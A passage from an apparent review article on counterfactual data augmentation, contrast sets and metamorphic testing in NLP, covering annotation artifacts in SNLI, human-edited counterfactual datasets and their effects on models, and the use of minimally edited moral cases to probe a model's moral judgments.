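# Counterfactual data augmentation and metamorphic testing in natural language processing, and their use in generating moral test cases

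## Why edited pairs are used to test language models

Counterfactual data augmentation and metamorphic testing both involve changing one thing in a text and comparing what a language model does with the two versions. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers add edited copies of texts, with the answers changed to match, to a model's training data. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering. A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, and can check that instead. Researchers in natural language processing adopted both techniques, largely for tasks where people mostly agree on the answer, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Some now edit moral cases in the same way to find out what a model's moral judgments depend on.

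Researchers use edited pairs to test language models because ordinary test scores turned out to be less informative than they looked. The clearest example comes from a task called natural language inference.

### A test that a model could pass on half the question

In natural language inference, a model judges how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote one sentence that was definitely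 true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the example given to workers, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" was followed by "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

A label is the answer that counts as correct for a text or, here, for a pair of sentences. Researchers hold back part of the data, called the test set, from training so they can see how a model does on items it has not seen. Here the test set has 10,000 pairs. Four more people judged each of these pairs, and the label was the answer that at least three of the five had chosen. A model's accuracy is the share of test items for which its answer matches the label. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so a program that always gives the most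 common one has an accuracy of 34%.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 69% on the test set without receiving any premises. This should be nearly impossible, because nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a sentence they have not read. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% with a simpler program that used only single words and pairs of neighboring words.

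This happens because workers who have to write many sentences quickly fall back on habits, and the habits differ by label. An easy way to contradict a caption about people doing things is to write that someone is asleep or that nobody is there. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed sentences tend to be short and generic, while neutral ones tend to be long and often add a purpose. They suspect that the worked example prompted some of these habits, since "animal" and "outdoors" often appear in entailments. They called such patterns annotation artifacts. An artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was made and predicts the label without bearing on the task. Artifacts make the dataset as a whole faulty without making any single pair wrong.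 For example, the sentence about the couch does contradict the one about the field.

If a model learns in training that "nobody" means contradiction, the test set does not expose the mistake, because the same workers wrote it with the same habits and the rule still works there. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call such problems systematic gaps. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in an SNLI entailment, in either the training or the test data, so the test does not penalize a model that handles these words wrongly.

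It is harder to say how much this inflates scores. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three strong models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap suggests that give-away words inflate scores, but it is not conclusive, because pairs without them may also be inherently harder.

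Few developers of large language models still report natural language inference scores, as Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lost in Inference*, but the problem seen in 2018 also affects newer tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests from the options alone, without the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of hard exam questions with ten options each, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

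Replacing hurried workers with a language model does not solve the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three language models the original SNLI instructions, and hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the results. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. More careful dataset builders now write rules against the known habits. For *SEA-NLI*, a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) forbade their text generator to build contradictions by adding "not", kept the hypotheses for each premise within four words of each other in length, and banned words such as "always". In a pilot they still found frequent words that went with particular labels, and had to ban those too.

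### What a model could do and what it does

A score of 69% from hypotheses alone proves that a model could do fairly well on SNLI while ignoring the premise, but not that a model given both sentences does ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made this point in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, and the method they used to settle the question is the basis for everything that follows.

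One SNLI pair was edited by changing only the premise. In the original, a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the edited premise, the girl sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows. Any artifacts in the hypothesis are present in both pairs, so they cannot explain a difference between the model's two answers. A model that disregards the premise must give the same answer for both pairs, and at least one of those answers will be wrong.

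One can even predict how often such a model will fail. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers rewrite SNLI premises twice, once for each of the two labels that the pair did not originally have. A hypothesis-only classifier doesn't see the premise, so it gives the same answer for the original pair and both rewrites. It was right on 69% of the original pairs, so it is wrong on both rewrites of those. For the other 31%, it is right on exactly one of the two rewrites. Its accuracy on the rewrites should therefore be half of 31%, or 15.5%, and they measured 15.4%.

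Models that get both sentences do much better than that, but their accuracy still drops on edited pairs. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on all of SNLI, its accuracy fell from 90% on the original pairs to 54% on those with rewritten premises. Srikanth and Rudinger used RoBERTa, a stronger related model, and wrote their own edits, choosing pairs likely to contain artifacts. RoBERTa labeled between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI pairs correctly for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. So these models do use the premise, but artifacts still reduce their accuracy. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the question to more tasks and found that reliance on part of the input varies with the task and the dataset, which seems the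 safest general statement.

Edited pairs can show whether a model actually uses a shortcut that a test makes available. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step where things went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the test's builders had planted the errors, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in all but one run. Finding where the reasoning stopped was therefore enough to score 99.7%, without reading what the log said. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, which moved the cue and left the error where it was. General-purpose models lost at most 9 points. Models trained on this test's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, although nothing in their original scores of nearly 100% had revealed the problem.

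Finding no artifact is also weak evidence that a dataset has none. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a variant of SNLI with one code word planted in the premise and another in the hypothesis, which reveal the label only in combination. A classifier given only one of the sentences cannot exploit the code, but a model given both can use it to get every label right.

### Two uses, two expectations

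Researchers use edited texts for both training and testing. Kaushik and colleagues train models on them. When the same hypothesis appears under three premises with three different labels, it no longer predicts the label by itself, and a hypothesis-only classifier trained on their edited pairs did no better than guessing. For testing, Gardner and colleagues want experts to write a few variants of each test item, mostly with a different label from the original, and to keep those variants out of the training data so that models cannot learn the editors' habits.

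A bad edit among thousands of training examples only adds a little noise, but in a test it can lead to a false finding about the model. Gardner and colleagues add that a failure shows the model gets part of the task wrong, but a pass confirms little even when the edits are flawless, because nobody can write every relevant variant.

The tester also has to decide whether each edit should change the program's answer, as it should with the girl and the ox. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) instead replaces words such as "man" with an emoji, which keeps the meaning and therefore the correct answer the same. Each kind of test is of little use without the other, because a program that gives one answer to everything passes every test where the answer should stay the same, and a program that changes its answer after any edit does well on many tests where the answer should change.

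For this reason, some researchers score each pair as a unit. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English. A model that gets only one half of a pair right scores 50% for accuracy but zero for consistency on that pair. Simple classifiers reached accuracies of 68% to 93%, but their consistency was no higher than 82%. A frontier language model got everything right, so edited pairs are not inherently hard, and on a well-understood task they may reveal no errors in the best models.

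### Ana's promise

Moral cases are less well understood. Take a very small one as the source case, the original text from which a tester makes variants:

- **Source case:** Ana promised to help a friend move on Saturday. She stays home.
- **Variant A:** Ana promised to help a friend move on Sunday. She stays home.
- **Variant B:** Ana promised to help a friend move on Saturday. Her child falls ill, and she stays home.
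- **Variant C:** Ana promised to help a friend, who is elderly and alone, move on Sunday. She stays home.

Suppose a tester asks a model whether Ana did something wrong, and for the source case the model answers yes.

Variant A changes only a morally irrelevant detail, so the verdict should stay the same. If the model now excuses Ana, the day of the week may be influencing its moral judgment, which would be a defect on any moral theory. The model's verdicts may also vary when the text hasn't changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made similar edits, to the place, the weather or the time of day, in 2,939 real dilemmas from an internet forum. These light surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited dilemmas. One changed verdict on variant A is therefore almost no evidence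 of a defect until the tester has submitted the source case several times. An unchanged verdict is mildly reassuring, but a model that condemns every broken promise would also pass.

Variant B is the test for that model. Most people accept a sick child as a reason for breaking a promise of this size, so the model should judge Ana less harshly. If it does, the illness probably affects its judgment, though B is also longer than the source case, and a careful tester would add an irrelevant sentence of equal length to rule out the effect of length. If the verdict does not change, the result is harder to interpret than it would be in SNLI. The model may have missed the excuse, or it may apply a strict view of promises on which Ana still did wrong, only less so, which a yes-or-no question cannot capture.

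Variant C was meant to change only the day in variant A, but the edit also made the friend elderly and without other help. If the model's answer changes, or it blames Ana more severely, the tester cannot tell whether the day or the friend's situation caused the difference. Worse, a tester who thinks the edit is harmless will record an inconsistency, even though a harsher verdict may be right because an elderly person with no other help has more to lose. An unchanged "yes" is no more informative. It may be that neither detail affected the model's judgment, or that the friend's age did but the answer was already as harsh as the question allowed.

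Such accidents occurred when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model write their variants. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 and both judged that every variant kept the central conflict, but only 94% passed all the checks. The rest had faults such as a shift in tone or a detail out of place. A 6% failure rate is good for automatic editing, but it is not far below the 7.5% of verdicts that the surface edits changed, so even minor faults could affect a finding of that size.

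If the correct label for an edited SNLI pair is in doubt, researchers can show the pair to five people and use the majority's label. But all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, and when Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 supposed errors by a strong model on a related dataset, they found some ambiguity in every one. Ana's case is harder, because a majority label can show what people think of her without settling whether she did wrong. Software testers call the lack of any authority on the correct output the oracle problem, and they have ways to work around it. Which of those ways, and which of the methods and warnings from language processing, still apply when the edited texts are moral cases?

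## Datasets of human-edited counterfactuals and contrast sets

The term counterfactual data augmentation comes from work on gender bias, where the edits were simple enough for a program to make. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, studied coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a program should link "he" to "the doctor", and should be just as confident when the pronoun is "she", but the neural systems of the time were not. Lu and colleagues used a list of word pairs such as he/she and actor/actress to swap the gendered words in the training texts, then added the swapped copies to the training data with their labels unchanged. For one system, this cut the measured gender bias about occupations by 66% without lowering its ordinary score.

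Even these edits needed exceptions. "Queen Elizabeth" can't become "King Elizabeth", so gendered words that referred to a named person stayed unchanged, and "her" had to become "him" or "his" depending on the grammar. A word list can still produce nonsense. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives the example of a biography in which Amy's Bachelor of Science degree became Frank's "Spinster of Science".

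Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton wanted to edit film reviews so that the correct label changed and as little else as possible did, whereas a gender swap leaves the correct label unchanged. In 2019, no word list could make the edits they wanted, so they paid people to make them.

### How the workers edited

The instructions required workers to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The third requirement removes artifacts. If a worker turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one and leaves the word "horror" alone, the word appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. A worker who wrote a new positive review from scratch might well have picked a romance, which would have left "horror" associated with negative reviews.

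The reviews came from a standard dataset of 50,000 IMDb film reviews labeled positive or negative. Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the remaining training reviews, half of them positive, and gave each to two workers to revise. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers kept one revision at random.

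They also drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, and each pair needed four edits. Workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two labels the pair didn't have, leaving the premise unchanged, and then rewrote the premise in the same way, leaving the original hypothesis unchanged. Three other workers judged every edited pair. If all three agreed, the researchers accepted their judgment, and otherwise the researchers decided themselves. They kept a pair only if all four edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The edited film reviews had no such independent check of their labels, because only the researchers checked them.

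Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. Editing a review took about five minutes and editing an SNLI sentence about four, so editors made roughly $8 to $10 an hour. The whole study cost $10,778, and the final data contain edits by 518 people.

Some edits to reviews were blunt, such as changing one of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie to one of the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Others were more subtle. One worker put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to turn praise into sarcasm, and another changed a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". In SNLI, workers swapped people and objects, changed numbers, and added or removed negations. One had to edit a caption about an exhausted woman in a cycling competition so that "A tall person on a bike" followed from it, and did so by making the competition "for people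 above 7 ft". This edit arguably satisfies all three instructions, but the resulting caption seems unrealistic.

Two workers who edited the same review seldom changed the same words. Kaushik and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that either had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest reviews. So an edit shows one way to reverse a label, and there are usually many others. Reading the edited words as the only ones on which the label depends would be a mistake, especially for longer texts. A moral dilemma of several paragraphs presumably leaves editors at least as much choice as a long review does.

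### What the edits did to the models

The best-known result concerns a Bi-LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a text in both directions and was common before BERT. After training on 1,707 original reviews, it classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the revised reviews alone reversed the pattern, with 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals, so edited text evidently has its own peculiarities that a model can pick up. Training on both kinds gave 81.7% on the originals (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on the revisions.

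A Bi-LSTM trained on as many reviews as the combined set contained, all of them original, reached only 59.6% accuracy on the revised reviews, so the combined set's doubled size is unlikely to explain the improvement. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of other text, had much less room to improve. After training on the small set of originals, its accuracy was 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones.

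The artifacts visibly disappear in a simpler classifier that assigns a weight to each word. When trained on original reviews, it used "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words lost their weight when the training data included the revisions. The models also did better on other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, adding revisions instead of more originals raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%, although one of the five models got slightly worse. Later studies found that such augmentation may not help.

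For SNLI, the accuracy of BERT in percent was as follows.

| Training data | Original pairs | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 pairs with rewritten premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 pairs with rewritten hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 6,600 pairs, both kinds of rewrite | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 8,300 pairs, originals and both kinds of rewrite | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
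| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the two sets of 8,300 pairs. Using edited pairs for four fifths of the data lowered the score on ordinary pairs by about 4 points and raised it on rewritten premises by 20. BERT trained on sixty times as many pairs, all original, still scored 10 points lower on rewritten premises than BERT trained on the mixed set.

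BERT had much less trouble with rewritten hypotheses than with rewritten premises, probably because workers who rewrote hypotheses often introduced new artifacts that pointed to the correct label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI was right on 53.2% of the rewritten hypotheses, while always giving the same answer would score only about 35%. Workers who turned a hypothesis into a contradiction must often have used the same kinds of words as the original workers. When only the premise is rewritten, the hypothesis keeps its old artifacts, which point to the wrong label.

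### What makes a pattern spurious

The word "horror" does predict negative reviews in the data, and models are trained to use what predicts the label, so it is not obvious why a model shouldn't use this word. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton drew on the theory of causality to explain why. They call an association spurious if it comes from confounding, for example from a common cause, rather than from one thing affecting the other. Suppose that horror films tend to have small budgets. A small budget then makes both the word "horror" and a bad review more likely, but changing the genre named in a review would not make the review more favorable.

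This doesn't yet explain why a model would rely on the genre when the reviewer's opinion is there in the text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked through a toy model with four quantities:

- *z*, a hidden common cause
- *x₁* = *bz* + noise, the wording that expresses the opinion
- *x₂* = *cz* + noise, the genre
- *y* = *ax₁* + noise, the label

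With perfect measurements, a linear regression that predicts *y* from a weighted sum of *x₁* and *x₂* gives *x₁* the weight *a* and *x₂*, the genre, the weight zero. If *x₁* is measured with error, the genre becomes useful because it carries information about *z* and therefore about the true value of *x₁*. When *a*, *b*, *c* and all the variances, including that of the error, equal 1, the weight on *x₁* falls from 1 to 0.6 and the weight on *x₂* rises from 0 to 0.2. On this account, the measurement error corresponds to a neural network's imperfect recognition of how people express opinions. Minimal editing removes the benefit of using the genre, because each value of *x₂* now appears with both labels.

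The same paper offers a second reading, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words, and the editor guesses what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. Both readings lead to the same prediction. If the edited words are the ones that matter, replacing them with random words in the training texts should hurt performance, especially on other kinds of text, while replacing everything else should improve performance there somewhat. For a simple classifier of film reviews, replacing the edited words lowered the score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. In natural language inference, replacing the other words also lowered scores, but by much less than replacing the edited ones. These results fit the theory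 loosely, and the researchers who proposed it called their analysis speculative.

A deeper difficulty is that many features are neither irrelevant nor decisive. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, used two probabilities to compare the name of a film's director with the word "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that a text would lose its label if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are low for the director's name. But "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. The hypothesis that a differential "will not grow" contradicts the premise that it "compounds to a hefty sum over time". The word "not" is necessary there because the contradiction depends on it, but it isn't sufficient, since many sentences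 with "not" contradict nothing.

The causal definition doesn't clearly classify a word like "not", which affects the label but was also overused by SNLI's workers when they had to write contradictions. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two meanings that researchers give to "spurious correlation": any link between a single feature and the label, or only a link without a direct causal explanation. "Promised" in Ana's case is a feature like "not". Without the promise, she has probably done nothing wrong by staying home, but the sick child shows that a promise is not enough to make staying home wrong. Ignoring the word would therefore make a model worse rather than more robust.

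The distinction also affects how to test. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and expect the same answer, but has to keep a necessary feature and change the text around it, which can make the text harder in other ways. For example, models often predict that a hypothesis follows from a premise if it reuses the premise's words. Joshi and colleagues found that, on pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow, RoBERTa was right 56.2% of the time in a purpose-built test set and 93.6% of the time in an ordinary dataset. The purpose-built pairs contained constructions that were rare in the training data, so reliance on word overlap does not fully explain the low score.

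### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues moved the editing from the training data to the test. They start from a test item *x* and some measure of distance *d* between texts. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all nearby texts together with their correct labels:

{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}

A contrast set *C*(*x*) is a sample from this set, usually of texts whose label differs from that of *x*. One example pairs two photographs with the true statement that one of them shows two chow dogs, similar in color and pose, facing each other. The statement becomes false if the dogs become cats, if "two" becomes "three", or if a different photograph replaces one of the pair. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for *d* and leave experts to judge what counts as similar but meaningfully different.

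The score that goes with a contrast set is strict. If *ŷ*(*x′*) is the model's answer to *x′*, the model is consistent on *C*(*x*) only when

*ŷ*(*x′*) = *y′* for every (*x′*, *y′*) in *C*(*x*)

One wrong answer and the whole set counts as a failure. In their reported scores, the original item has to be right as well.

Consistency, the share of contrast sets a model gets entirely right, can differ a great deal from accuracy. Suppose there are four sets, each with an original and three variants. A model that gets one whole set wrong and everything else right has an accuracy and a consistency of 75%. A model that gets exactly one item wrong in each set has the same accuracy but a consistency of zero. Real classifiers can also differ in this way. On the 163 pairs about misogyny in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* and some unpaired items, two simple programs both had an accuracy of 76.7%, but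 one got 62.6% of the pairs right and the other 52.8%.

Consistency scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get every item right in 81% of pairs but in only 59% of sets of five.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores are percentages, but the metric varies by dataset, so they are best compared within a row.

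| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
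| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that need pronouns resolved | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 points for PERSPECTRUM and by 25.7 for DROP. On DROP, the model scored highest on questions to which the experts had added reasoning steps (67.5) and lowest on questions where they had only changed the order of events (47.3), so harder questions do not seem to explain the fall.

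The most revealing case is the parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right for only 17.3% of such pairs. It apparently attached the phrase based on the words "demanded talks with", regardless of what came next. The same type of parser scores above 95% on a standard test, which would probably never have revealed the problem because sentences that share those three words are so rare.

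Models may have scored lower on the variants because the variants were harder or badly made. To check this, some of the researchers took the tests for four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. They scored 0.4 to 3 points lower on the variants than on the originals for three datasets and 6.8 points lower for Quoref. The models' scores fell further on all four, so difficulty can't explain the whole drop, though it may explain a fair part of it for Quoref. The researchers also knew the datasets well, so they weren't typical readers.

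### Who should write the variants

Gardner and colleagues want the people who built a dataset to write its contrast sets, because they know which abilities the dataset is meant to test, and those are hard to explain to a paid worker in a page of instructions. Writing the variants also takes little time. Most took one to three minutes, so one person could write a thousand in about a week, although the grammar examples took about fifteen minutes each.

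Experts and paid workers edited the same film reviews, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. BERT lost 9.6 points on the experts' edits and 4.9 on the workers' edits in the closest matching run by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. Either the experts wrote more probing variants or they wrote odder ones, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

They also advise against running a model while writing. An editor who sees the model's answers will drift toward edits that model gets wrong. The resulting dataset will reflect that model's weaknesses, making it look worse than its rivals, and may have little to do with the task. They do let editors check the model's answers to a few trial edits to decide which phenomena deserve the effort. They objected to fully automatic editing because a program that can reliably push a text across the boundary must already be able to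 do the task. That was a good reason in 2020, but it is weaker now that language models can do many of these tasks, and researchers do use them to write edits.

The advice carries over only partly to moral cases. Someone who writes variants of Ana's promise can avoid looking at a model's verdicts, but the builders of a moral dataset are not authorities on its labels in the way that the builders of a grammar dataset are.

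### Newer models

All the model scores so far in this section come from older models (Bi-LSTMs, BERT and the 2020 parser), so they don't show what current models can do. Researchers still use the method, and *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) lists ethical judgments among the many tasks to which they have applied contrast sets.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a similar dataset for mathematics, *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 hard competition problems in two ways, with as few changes as possible. Both edits changed the answer, but only one left the original solution method usable. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the edited problems where the original method still worked, and 78.5% of those where it didn't.

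Part of that drop comes from added difficulty, because the students were told to make the second kind of problem harder. But some errors look like a new form of the old shortcut problem. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version puts the three in a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both of the others. The second speaker must then be in the middle, so the probability is a third as large, 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues examined a small sample of 20 o1-mini errors and attributed about 40% of them to this sort of memorization.

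Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, applied the all-or-nothing score to models from 2025 and 2026. They wrote 350 simple logic questions and four rewrites of each. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Random errors can't explain the drop, since five independent answers at 98.9% accuracy would all be right about 95% of the time. The model did worst when "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Double negatives also lowered its accuracy, but the passive voice made almost no difference. The gap was much smaller for o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, which got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions.

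Most of these rewrites leave the answer unchanged, so they are not contrast sets in the original sense. The one rewrite that reverses the answer caused few problems, and every model answered both the original and the reversed question correctly for at least 92% of families. At least on short logic questions, these models handled edits that changed the answer more easily than edits that did not.

A frontier model's perfect score on the misogyny pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper calls that model an "author-model ceiling" and supplies separate software for testing other models independently, which suggests that the frontier model's own test was not fully independent.

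No contrast set covers every text near a test item, so even a perfect score by an independent model would prove little. The score is only an upper limit on how well the model does on those nearby texts. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power" and note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, describe a neural system that passed one test for gender bias and failed another. It scored 66.4 on a standard collection of texts and 65.9 on a copy with the genders reversed, so this test alone would have shown no notable bias. On sentences in which only knowledge of the situation shows whom a pronoun refers to, it scored 73.5 when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation and 51.2 when it did not. The ordinary texts had usually contained enough other clues for the system to resolve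 pronouns without the stereotype. After training on gender-swapped copies and two further corrections, the gap on the difficult sentences shrank to about one point. Zhao and colleagues caution in a footnote that their sentences can show that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias.

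## How edited data acquires artifacts of its own

When edited pairs made up four fifths of BERT's training data, its accuracy on rewritten SNLI premises rose by 20 points. But workers from the same group wrote both the training and test edits, following the same instructions, so BERT may have become better at natural language inference or only learned how these workers edit.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tried to find out which. They trained RoBERTa on three sets of data: the 8,300 original and edited pairs collected by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton; 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs; and the 1,700 original pairs alone, known as the seeds. They drew the ordinary sample five times so that the result would not depend on a single draw. They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same three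 labels as SNLI but takes its premises from ten kinds of text instead of photo captions.

RoBERTa did better on MNLI after training on the augmented set than after training on the seeds alone. But it did no better than after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

Results were similar on most of Huang, Liu and Bowman's special tests. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The addition is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but it contains "not", which is associated with contradiction in SNLI. Models trained on the augmented set, which added 6,600 edited pairs to the seeds, did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone. Huang, Liu and Bowman suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that the seeds already had.

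Edited pairs are also less varied, because editors who follow the instructions keep most of the source text. The ordinary set had 60,200 different four-word sequences and the augmented set had 42,500, about 70% as many. The seeds alone had 21,500, so adding the edits made the data almost five times as large but only about doubled the number of different sequences.

### Whether editing is cheaper

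An edited example that teaches a model less than a new one may still be worth having if it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this trade-off with BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Workers flipped the answers to questions by adding or removing at most four words, and other workers checked the answers. This turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000.

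Let *r* be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. A group of *c* questions, one new and the rest edited, costs as much as 1 + (*c* − 1)*r* new questions. With groups of four and a budget that would cover 1,500 new questions, a researcher gets 1,500 questions if *r* is 1, about 2,140 if *r* is 0.6, and 3,000 if *r* is one third.

When editing a question cost 0.6 times as much as writing a new one, RoBERTa models trained on the edited groups scored 9% higher on expert-written variants and 4.5% higher on questions from another dataset than models trained on new questions for the same money. When the costs were equal, the two kinds of data were about equally useful. As with SNLI, editing was the better use of the money when it produced more examples.

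The actual ratio between the cost of editing a question and the cost of writing a new one is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but they did not know what BoolQ's builders had paid, so they guessed that a new one would cost $0.60. For natural language inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman cite earlier work in which editing an example took about as long as writing one. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. The workers who edited BoolQ questions also kept editing until a trained model had low confidence in its answer, so some of the benefit may come from selecting hard questions rather than from editing itself.

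### What a model stops learning

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why good edits can still make a model worse. Suppose a premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the entailment into a contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis now appears once with each label. Minimal editing is meant to balance irrelevant words in this way, but here it also balances "two", which is relevant because changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Training only on the first edit therefore encourages a model to attend to verbs and ignore numbers.

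Joshi and He turned this into a small mathematical model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A text has robust features *xᵣ*, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features *xₛ*, whose relation to the label can change between training and testing. Given the label, both follow normal distributions:

*xᵣ* ~ *N*(*yμᵣ*, *I*) and *xₛ* ~ *N*(*yμₛ*, *I*)

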